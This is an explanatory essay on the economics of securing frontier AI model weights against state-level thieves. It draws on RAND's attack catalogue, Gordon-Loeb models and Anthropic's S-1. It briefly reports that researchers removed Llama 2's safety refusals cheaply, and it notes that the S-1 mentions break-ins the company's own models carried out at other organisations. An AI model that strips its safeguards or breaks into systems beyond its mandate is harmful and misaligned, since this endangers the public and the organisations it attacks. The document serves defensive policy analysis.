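# Why AI developers may underinvest in security against well-resourced attackers

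## What do AI companies have to protect, and from whom?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. It has two things that rivals and foreign governments would like to have: the trained models, which are computer files, and the know-how for building better ones. It guards both with the usual measures of a technology firm, such as passwords, encryption, locked data centres and a security team. The developer pays for these defences, and they slow its research, but if a foreign intelligence service stole a dangerous model, much of the harm would fall on other people. The developer may therefore invest less in protecting its models than those people would want.

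### Weights, insights and distillation

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers and a relatively short program for combining them. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without training it.

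Training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training also takes data and much unpublished technique. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure in which the weights are arranged. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. The computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a piece of a word, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words). At half a cent per thousand tokens, GPT-4's reported training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are for 2023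 models, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it is the main reason a copy is worth nearly as much as the original.

For some purposes, a stolen copy of a model is worth more than customer access. Developers watch for misuse and block customers who attempt it, but those controls run on the developers' own servers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without monitoring or restrictions and train it further for any purpose. The developer cannot take back a stolen copy, but the copy loses value as the developer builds newer models, which the thief does not get.

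Model weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a large outflow of data can at least be noticed. It also helps that few uses of a model require anyone to read the weights themselves. But the developer cannot keep its only copy offline, because paying customers use the model over the internet at all hours.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a method for refining a model after its main training, or a trick that makes it cheaper to run. They are found in code, documents and people's heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

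Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, with no research of his own, whereas a stolen insight is something he can apply to every model he trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. An adversary who obtained this method before publication could have made each of his own models much more usable, but he would have needed the chips, data and engineers to build them. Weights are useful to almost any thief, while the best insights are useful mainly to one who is already a serious competitor. Insights are also harder to guard, because some can be explained in a short conversation.

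Distillation is a third route. Someone asks a model a large number of questions, collects the outputs and trains another model on them. The second model picks up some of the first model's abilities, though the person who trained it never sees the first model's weights. Ordinary customer access may be enough. A developer can hamper distillation by limiting and monitoring what customers ask, but not by better securing the stored weights. A rival's success at distilling a model is therefore weak evidence about how well the developer guards its weights.

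### RAND's catalogue of attacks and attackers

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts about how someone might steal weights. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six worked on information security in government. From the interviews and the published literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. For most of these, they found real cases of successful use, usually against targets other than AI companies.

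The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, abusing genuine credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less well protected copy of the file. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation and tampering with machine-learning software. The remaining four are unusual forms of access to data (such as wiretaps or the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. Strong defences in one category do not make up for weak defences in another; excellent encryption, for example, is of little use against an employee who is authorised to decrypt the file.

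The authors then sort attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to what a single operation has at its disposal.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
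| OC4 | Leading state group, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable state, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

Insiders fit awkwardly into this scheme. An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether that person acts alone or was planted, recruited or coerced by an adversary. An insider has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access, and the scheme puts the two in the same class because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment. The argument about underinvestment mainly concerns the well-resourced attackers in classes OC4 and OC5.

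To each class corresponds a security level for model weights:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who fire off attacks at no particular target.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever target is easiest.
- SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most of the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top states can each run more than 100 a year.
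- SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND (2024) defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. Each level has a list of measures and includes everything required at the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence gives some idea of how much the requirements increase: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for calibration and says explicitly that they are not a standard anyone must comply with.

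Experts estimate that attackers differ widely in their chances of success. According to RAND's (2024) press release for the report, an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 percent chance. The table gives that estimate and six others from Nevo and colleagues, as percentages.

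| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software | up to 20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | 60–80 | over 80 |
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 40–60 | 60–80 | over 80 | over 80 | over 80 |
| Compromising services or equipment from suppliers | up to 20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | over 80 | over 80 |
| Bribery | up to 20 | up to 20 | 60–80 | 60–80 | over 80 |
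| Planting a job candidate | up to 20 | up to 20 | up to 20 | 40–60 | over 80 |
| Getting past physical access controls | up to 20 | up to 20 | up to 20 | 40–60 | over 80 |
| Distillation | up to 20 | up to 20 | 20–40 | 20–40 | 40–60 |

Each figure in the table is the chance that a single operation against an average technology company, with protection at about SL1, brings the attacker one useful step closer to the weights. Several more steps may remain, so the chance that a state would steal a frontier model's weights could be lower. A developer with better defences should also do better than the table. However, the chance that at least one of several attacks succeeds is higher than the chance for a single attack. If ten attackers each had a 20 percent chance, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeded would be 89 percent.

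The figures are also rough averages of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed fairly well about the three weaker classes of attacker and much less about states. The estimates for AI-specific methods, including distillation, came with a warning that the nature of these attacks could change very rapidly, so those 2024 estimates deserve the least weight now.

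### How a state differs from a criminal

OC4 attackers differ from OC3 attackers partly in size, but a state can also do things that a criminal group cannot. Nine of the 38 attack methods have the lowest score for all three weaker classes and a higher score for states. The paper gives the number as "eight" in one place and "about a dozen" in another. They include planting a job candidate, evading physical access controls and armed break-in. Criminals can also bribe and extort, and the experts rated their chances at both as good. But they usually lack the ability to combine all this in one operation, with legal cover at home and access to communications networks.

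Well-resourced attackers can compromise a supply chain, for example. RAND recounts that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened the devices it sold. The agencies could have read the encrypted messages of even a customer that followed every rule of good practice.

Well-resourced attackers can also exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a rich criminal group can buy one or two, while a state may have dozens. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to report them to the state before they tell the maker. The number of zero-days matters because defenders use several barriers, so that if one fails the next should hold, and monitoring software that should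 raise the alarm. An attacker with two zero-days will probably reach a barrier he cannot pass, but one with fifty can defeat each barrier in turn and the monitoring software as well.

States can also take years over an attack. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day goes undetected by outsiders for a median of five years after its discovery, and Nevo and colleagues note that most advanced attack groups persist for years before anyone discovers them. A state's recruit can spend just as long working his way towards important people and systems.

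Security specialists often judge a defence by how much it would cost to break. This works well against criminals, who must expect to earn more than they spend, but badly against an intelligence service. The service has already paid for its tools, staff and access and can reuse them, so one more operation costs it much less than the full price. It also does not need to sell what it steals. The upper budget of an OC5 operation, $1 billion, is about thirteen times the reported cost of training GPT-4. Spending that much would be absurd as a business venture, but a government that wanted the capability for its armed forces, or feared falling behind, might still think it worth the price.

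None of this shows that any state has made an AI company a top-priority target. Even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently. Outsiders have little evidence about such targeting. Many of the national security experts Nevo and colleagues consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What was feasible in 2024

Nevo and colleagues list eight measures that frontier developers should treat as urgent. They recommend that developers write a security plan against weight theft, keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which staff and software use the model. They also recommend a programme against insider threats, several layers of defence, and hiring outsiders to attack the developer's systems as a real adversary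 would. The eighth measure is confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data even while a processor is working on it.

According to the report, "most" of these steps were feasible "within about a year given prioritization", and frontier developers had not yet put them fully in place. The press release changed "most" to "all". This small difference matters because the report describes confidential computing as harder than the rest, and in mid-2024 the technique was not ready for production use. The gap between what was feasible and what developers had done is the report's most useful finding on underinvestment, because it concerns steps that a company could take with known methods if it prioritized them. The report does not estimate what those steps would cost.

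"Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," RAND concluded in mid-2024. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect a system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state, and a commercial model has to be connected for customers to use it. Some of the equipment RAND wanted did not exist, such as a device that would hold the weights and let out only the model's answers, much as banks and others use sealed hardware modules to hold cryptographic keys. RAND also called for completely isolated networks for training and research. Developing and installing all this might take about five years, and RAND doubted it would happen unless someone outside the companies pressed for it.

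They added that SL5 would likely require help from the national security community. One likely reason is that few private companies have much experience with the measures it calls for. These include protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence, hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources, and an ongoing search for unreported flaws.

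The experts disagreed about how much of this is necessary, most sharply over the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every class of attacker, in which case strong protection would cost much less than the RAND levels imply. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, the last and most expensive measures add very little protection.

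### What counts as underinvestment

The private loss from a theft is the harm to the company itself through lost sales, a damaged reputation, legal claims and the loss of its lead over competitors. The social loss is the harm to everyone, including the company. If a hostile government used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, the social loss would include all the damage, but the developer would bear only a small part of it.

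A developer underinvests in security when it spends less money or research time on it than it would if it took the full social loss into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $10 million and lowers the expected private loss by $6 million and the expected social loss by $30 million. A company that considers only its own costs and losses will reject the measure, though society would gain a net $20 million from it. The definition includes research time because a developer can have a generous security budget and still refuse any precaution that slows its researchers.

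Under this definition, showing that a developer underinvested means showing that it passed over an available measure whose full benefit, to everyone, exceeded its full cost. A breach alone does not prove this, because security "is never perfect", as Sella Nevo put it in RAND's press release, and a company that had spent exactly the right amount could still be breached. The absence of a known breach does not prove that a company invested enough, because capable attackers can stay hidden for a long time. Falling short of SL5 does not prove underinvestment either, since no company could have bought that level of security in 2024 and many models may not need it.

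## Why might a company spend less on security than society needs?

Economists call the harm that a theft does to people outside the company an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Pollution is the usual example. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money, while the towns downstream suffer the damage. A developer that leaves a weakness in its defences also saves money and research time, while other people bear part of the risk. How much it underinvests depends on how much of the total loss it would bear itself.

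### What a theft costs, and who pays

The company's own loss is mostly commercial. A competitor with stolen weights can offer a similar product without paying for the training, and a leaked insight can save a rival months of experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this danger in its October 2026 S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned that copying could erode what sets its products apart and let competitors launch cheaper ones. After a theft, a company would also have to pay for the investigation and repairs, and perhaps for lawsuits and fines, and some customers might no longer trust it with their data.

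Public figures for these losses are rare, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and consist of a few lines of code, according to the Romanian news site TechRider (*CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*). The figure could refer to what such a secret cost to find, what it saves in computing power or what a rival would pay for it, and these amounts can differ widely.

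A stolen model harms people outside the company mainly if someone uses it without its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave a talk in February 2024 as head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In the talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he said that his research group had removed the refusals from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not capable enough for the result to matter much. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, the victims could be anywhere, and few of them would be the developer's customers.

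A rival state could also use a stolen model to plan military operations, sift through intercepted messages or find flaws in other countries' software. An older theft shows that a breach at one organization can harm another. Ladish recounts that Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its own files in a separate database that was not breached, but its officers often pose as diplomats, and a supposed diplomat who was missing from the stolen records stood out. As a result, the United States had to withdraw agents from posts around the world.

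Finally, a theft could speed up the race between developers. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Whoever stole the newest weights could close that gap in a day, leaving the leading developers less time to test their next models before a rival caught up. Ladish adds that those most willing to steal a model are probably under heavy pressure to catch up, so they are unlikely to take the precautions its developer had planned.

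If a thief sells cheap copies of a stolen model, the developer loses revenue but customers save money, so part of the developer's loss is not a loss to society. If the model is harmless, the developer could lose more than society does and have reason to spend too much on security. The argument that developers underinvest therefore applies to models that are dangerous, or strategically valuable, in the wrong hands.

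### Why the company's own loss is smaller

**The owner keeps its copy.** A developer whose model weights are copied can still serve its customers. It loses sales only if the thief competes for those customers, and an intelligence service has little reason to do that. A state that secretly used a stolen model for espionage or weapons research might never take a single customer from the developer, though this is one of the cases in which other people have most to fear. The F-35 fighter is a comparable case. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, by Ladish's figure, and China stole many of the designs. The United States could still fly its F-35s, but it had lost part of its advantage over China, which harms a country and its allies more than a manufacturer.

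**The theft may go unnoticed.** Customers leave and victims sue only if they learn what happened. Ladish says that most attacks by states are never detected, citing leaked records of the US National Security Agency that list many targets never mentioned in any public account. The records are only indirect evidence, because a target list includes failed attempts and some victims may have known and kept quiet. But a company that keeps a theft quiet avoids much the same losses as one that never detects it.

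Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft costs a company $2 billion in lost sales whether or not anyone notices it, and another $8 billion in lost customers and legal claims if it becomes known. If the chance of discovery is 25 percent, the expected cost of a theft is $4 billion ($2 billion plus a quarter of $8 billion), compared with $10 billion if discovery were certain. The company also has mixed motives for looking for intruders, because good monitoring may stop a theft halfway but may also reveal a completed theft that would have cost the company much less if it had stayed hidden.

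**A company cannot lose more than it is worth.** Shareholders of a limited company can lose what they paid for their shares, but the law does not make them pay for damage the company cannot cover. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. For a company of Anthropic's size, this limit is very high. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and estimates before its share sale valued it at $1.5 to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

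The limit therefore matters for catastrophes. Suppose that a theft had a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion could lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss would be at most $1.5 billion, and it would have no financial reason to care about the other 85 percent. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model would reach its limit much sooner. Anthropic could in principle pay for $200 billion in damage, but it would have to do so only if somebody traced the harm to the stolen model and a court held the company responsible for what the thief did with it.

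**Insurance is limited.** An insurer that had to compensate the victims of a stolen model would assess the developer's security and charge more if it was weak. The developer would then pay for the risk to other people through its premiums. But such cover may not exist on the scale required. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its S-1 that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning covers AI disasters in general, whether or not a theft caused them.

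This cause is weaker than the other three, because insurance can also make a company less careful. A policy that covered the developer's own losses would give it less reason to prevent them. Insurance improves security only if the company would otherwise avoid paying for some of the damage and the insurer can tell good defences from bad ones. An insurer would find it hard to tell them apart because there is no public record of past weight thefts.

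### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a given piece of information. Their paper, *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), is still the usual starting point for such questions. The model uses these quantities:

- L is the loss if a breach happens.
- v is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing extra on security.
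- z is the amount the company spends.
- S is the probability of a breach after it has spent z.

Gordon and Loeb also include the probability of an attack as a factor in L, though the example below assumes that an attack is certain. They assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it. They also assume that the company cares only about its average loss, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million.

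One of the curves that fit these assumptions is

S = v / (az + 1)

where a measures how effective the spending is. If a is 1 per $100 million, the first $100 million cuts the risk to a half of v, the second to a third, the third to a quarter, and so on. The company wants to make the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss as small as possible:

total cost = z + vL / (az + 1)

To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to z and set it to zero:

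1 − vaL / (az + 1)² = 0

which gives

az + 1 = √(vaL)

If vaL is 1 or less, the company's best choice is to spend nothing. Otherwise, the best amount to spend grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so a loss four times as large justifies about twice the spending.

In an invented example, the probability of theft without extra spending (v) is 50 percent, and a is 1 per $100 million. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $200 billion. In units of $100 million, the company's loss (L) is 100, so vaL is 50 and its square root is 7.07. Subtracting 1 gives the company's spending, 6.07 units, or about $0.61 billion. For society, L is 2,000, so vaL is 1,000, its square root is 31.6, and the best spending is 30.6 units, or about $3.06 billion.

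| Invented example | Company's choice | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss taken into account | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Spending on security | $0.61 billion | $3.06 billion |
| Remaining risk of theft | 7.1% | 1.6% |
| Society's expected loss plus spending | $14.7 billion | $6.2 billion |

The company in this example underinvests even though it spends more than half a billion dollars on security and cuts the risk by a factor of seven. It stops at the point where another $1 million would lower its own expected loss by just $1 million. That same $1 million would lower society's expected loss by $20 million, because the social loss is twenty times the private one. As a result, society is $8.5 billion worse off than it could be. Spending the amount that is best for society would raise the company's own costs, including its expected loss, by about $1.9 billion, but it would make other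 people better off by more than $10 billion.

A company also has less reason to spend on security if a theft might go unnoticed. If that possibility reduces the private loss from $10 billion to $4 billion, as in the earlier example, the company spends only about $0.35 billion and the remaining risk rises to 11 percent.

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, for the two families of curves they studied, a company's best level of security spending is never more than about 37 percent (exactly 1/e) of its expected loss. The company in the invented example spends 12 percent of its expected loss of $5 billion. The rule is a useful reminder that a large loss does not justify unlimited spending.

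In a 2015 paper, *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added externalities by splitting the loss into a private part and a part that falls on others. The company counts only the private part when it minimises its costs, while the socially best spending accounts for both. The paper shows that the externality raises the socially best spending by at most 37 percent of the expected loss to others. In the example, that loss is half of $190 billion, so the ceiling is about $35 billion. The actual shortfall is $2.45 billion, so the ceiling is too loose to serve as an estimate of underinvestment.

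### Why a state attacker breaks the curve

The smooth curve rests on the assumption that each small measure adds a little safety, with the most cost-effective measures taken first. This may be wrong against a capable state, which can try one route after another, so a defence that blocks most of the routes may achieve little. Suppose a state has five independent ways to steal the weights, each with an 80 percent chance of success. With all five open, theft is almost certain. If the developer closes four of them completely, at great expense, the chance of theft is still 80 percent. Closing the fifth brings it to zero, a reduction about four times as large as the first four measures achieved together.

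The company then has to choose between buying a complete security package and doing little. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the package costs $5 billion and cuts the risk of theft from 50 to 10 percent, while anything cheaper leaves the risk unchanged. A theft would still cost the company $10 billion and society $200 billion. The package would lower the company's expected loss from $5 billion to $1 billion, but that $4 billion saving is less than the price, so the company doesn't buy it. Society's expected loss would have fallen from $100 billion to $20 billion, a saving of $80 billion.

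The externality does much more damage here than on the smooth curve, where the company stopped early but still did most of the security work. Here the company does nothing to defend against the state, and the risk stays at 50 percent. It may still have a large security budget and defend well against criminals, so an outsider who looked at its spending could easily miss the problem.

The decision can also change abruptly. The package is worth buying once the private loss exceeds $12.5 billion, because 40 percent of that is $5 billion, the package's cost. A company that expects to lose $10 billion would therefore refuse the package, but would buy all of it if the expected loss rose to $13 billion. On the smooth curve, the same increase would raise spending by only about $99 million.

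The original model allows for something similar. In the other family of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, S = v^(az+1), information that is very easy to steal is also very expensive to protect. They concluded that a company may do best to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information and spend nothing on the most vulnerable. With the invented figures above and v at 99 percent, a company with $10 billion to lose would spend nothing, because its first $1 million would lower the expected loss by slightly less than $1 million. The best amount for society would be about $30 billion. Kjell Hausken later showed, in *Returns to Information Security Investment* (2006), that the 37 percent ceiling can fail on other curves, including those where early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more.

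It is uncertain how closely real defences resemble the all-or-nothing case. Partial defences stop weaker attackers and can make a state choose another target. Ladish himself points out that advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose with some care, because an attack may expose a zero-day that cost millions of dollars to develop. Forcing a state to use up several zero-days therefore has some value, even if a sufficiently determined state would still get in. The experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed for RAND disagreed about whether the most expensive measures are necessary. If moderate defences already work well against states, the smooth curve is the better model and underinvestment is a matter of degree.

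### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic evidently knows about the threat from well-resourced attackers, since its S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, lists theft by states among the company's risks. According to Zhou, the filing calls model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. CBS News reports that it also names nation-states and company insiders as threats to Anthropic's models and other proprietary data, and mentions people who might seek a job under a false identity or press employees to hand over information.

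The filing describes these dangers largely as losses to Anthropic. According to Zhou's summary, the company could face regulatory action, reputational damage and lost business if it failed to keep foreign state actors from obtaining or misusing its technology. Another risk is that its models might improve too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which "could adversely affect our business", according to the Associated Press story *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News. The filing also warns that break-ins its own models had carried out at other organisations could harm the company's "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations", as quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

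This wording is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives, because one would expect it from any company, whether or not the company cares only about its private loss. The risk section of an S-1 is where a company tells investors what could reduce the value of their shares, so even a developer that worried a great deal about harm to strangers would have to explain how that harm could hurt its shareholders.

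The filing also addresses effects on people outside the company. It warns that copies could reproduce Claude's capabilities without Anthropic's safety controls and raise national security concerns, Zhou reports. It says that AI could "harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public-benefit purpose and the interests of everyone it affects. The prospectus warns that this may conflict with financial performance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the filing closely, thinks it understates how much Anthropic would pay for safety. He also notes that the founders will largely control the company through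 a special class of shares, so outside investors could not simply overrule them.

Anthropic's actions are better evidence than its descriptions of its risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed a new frontier model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by more than a month to strengthen the company's safeguards against theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic warned in the same investor document that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In his essay of 30 November, which StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said that no security incident had prompted it. This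 may be the same delay that Anthropic described to investors. According to Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei also described "costly delays" to releases and to the company's internal use of new models.

Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models that Amodei claims, so the delay was probably a significant sacrifice. A company that counted only its own losses might still have chosen it, because a developer worth more than a trillion dollars has a great deal to protect and might expect to gain from a reputation for caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, cannot show why the price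 rose, but investors did not punish the company that day. The delay is evidence against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure, but it does not show whether Anthropic was considering other people's losses or only its own, or whether six weeks was enough.

### The "incentive problem"

Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, argued that AI developers may underinvest in it. In 2022 he and a colleague, both part-time, made up Anthropic's entire security team. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people, with plans to double soon. He said developers have reasons to protect their weights, because the weights are very valuable to them and most people at these companies do not want bad things to happen. He thought these reasons might lead a company to reach SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders, and some companies to reach SL4.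 He believed the leading developers would need SL5, the level for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states, but thought it very unlikely that these reasons would lead any company to reach it.

He gives two reasons. The necessary research might take five years, a RAND estimate he hopes is too high. SL5 might also take up about a third of an AI company's total budget, so a developer that paid for it would fall behind those that did not. He calls this a tragedy of the commons and concludes that companies would not reach SL5 without heavy government involvement.

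Ladish says his estimate that SL5 would take a third of a developer's budget is a guess. Under the Gordon-Loeb rule, security spending should never exceed 37 percent of the expected loss, so a company would spend that much only if its expected loss from theft were at least about 90 percent of its budget. At a 50 percent chance of theft, one theft would have to cost the company about 1.8 times its budget. The rule may not hold against states, but even without it, a company that considered only its own losses would need an expected loss of at least a third of its budget to justify the spending. A theft is unlikely to cost that much if the developer keeps its models and customers and perhaps never learns of it. So if Ladish is roughly right about the price, he is probably also right that companies lack the incentive to pay it. His argument would be much weaker if SL5 cost only 3 percent of the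 budget.

The talk is also more than two years old. Ladish had left Anthropic well before he gave it, and he called his judgement that most developers stood between SL2 and SL3 an "informed guess". Developers have grown much larger since then, so the same security spending would now take a smaller share of their budgets.

One of his own examples, the theft of the F-35 plans, shows that incentives are only part of the problem. The secrets in effect belonged to the American government, which would suffer from their loss and so had a strong reason to prevent it. China still got many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to get further.

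### Two losses that nobody has measured

On the model's smooth curve, the company spends too little whenever society loses more from a theft than the company does and some spending is worthwhile for society. But the size of the shortfall depends on numbers nobody has. The ratio of twenty to one in the examples is invented. The private loss is uncertain because no developer has publicly reported a theft of frontier weights and what it cost. The social loss depends on what the stolen AI model can do, who takes it and how far behind the thief was, and much of it would come from rare disasters for which there are no data. Gordon and Loeb left catastrophic losses out of their model because a decision-maker facing ruin would not consider only the average outcome.

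The model also assumes that the attacker does not adapt. It starts with a fixed probability v, which spending reduces along a known curve. A real intelligence service watches its target and changes its methods, and it tries harder as the AI model becomes more valuable. The curve for defending frontier weights is unknown, as are the losses, and the economic model leaves out most of the research time that security takes up.

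The all-or-nothing example shows how much a company's decision can depend on the missing figures. The company bought strong security once its own loss from a theft passed $12.5 billion, which is less than 1 percent of the value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. If a theft would cost such a developer 2 percent of its value, that loss is reason enough to buy the package, however large the harm to others. But it will refuse if the theft would be secret and cost it a tenth of 1 percent, leaving everyone else to bear the risk.

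## How does defending against a state slow research?

Much of the burden of defending against a state is lost research time, which the Gordon-Loeb model largely leaves out. An AI researcher changes some code, runs an experiment, looks at the result and tries again, perhaps many times a day, and asks a colleague when something puzzles her. Security measures slow some of these steps and rule out others. A rich developer can pay for guards and thick walls without its researchers noticing much, but money helps less when a researcher has to wait for someone to approve her code.

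In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's SL5, the security level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, into concrete requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole document. The first draft, from March 2026, contains 43 security requirements, called controls, in ten families such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management. Almost all are adapted from the main catalogue of controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organisations already follow.

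Under the draft, a developer does its most sensitive work on a separate network with no connection to the internet. This network contains smaller sealed-off areas, called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights of models the developer considers dangerous or valuable enough for SL5, and the machines that use those weights directly. Researchers do everything else on the rest of the network, under looser rules.

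### Measures around the weights

Every copy of the weights is another that a thief could steal, and every person with access is someone a thief could bribe, deceive or threaten. Confining the weights to a few enclaves removes most of these openings, but researchers can then no longer copy a model to whichever machine is free and experiment on it there. This most affects researchers who train a finished model further or study its inner workings, because they need the weights themselves. Those who only need the model's answers can send it questions from outside the enclave and may hardly notice the difference. Part of this restriction is not new, since RAND's SL2 benchmark already keeps weights off laptops.

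Isolating the network stops hackers from reaching the weights or sending them out over the internet, but it does not stop every attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a count by the security company ESET of 17 sets of malicious software that used USB devices to attack isolated networks. Isolation also means that researchers can no longer look up a paper, download a software library or fetch a new dataset on the machines where they work. Everything from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools search it for poisoned training data and hidden instructions meant to manipulate a model, and people review some or all of what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so researchers would accept the delay in exchange for partial protection.

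Isolation also has a commercial cost, because a model on this network cannot serve customers over the internet. The paper assumes a developer that is close to automating its own research and so earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. For a developer that still depends on revenue from customers, taking its best model off the market would probably cost more than all the lost research time.

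#### Limits on data leaving the enclave

An intruder who gets into an enclave still has to get the weights out. The draft requires hardware that physically limits how much data can leave per second, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. This works because the weights are much larger than the text researchers need from a model.

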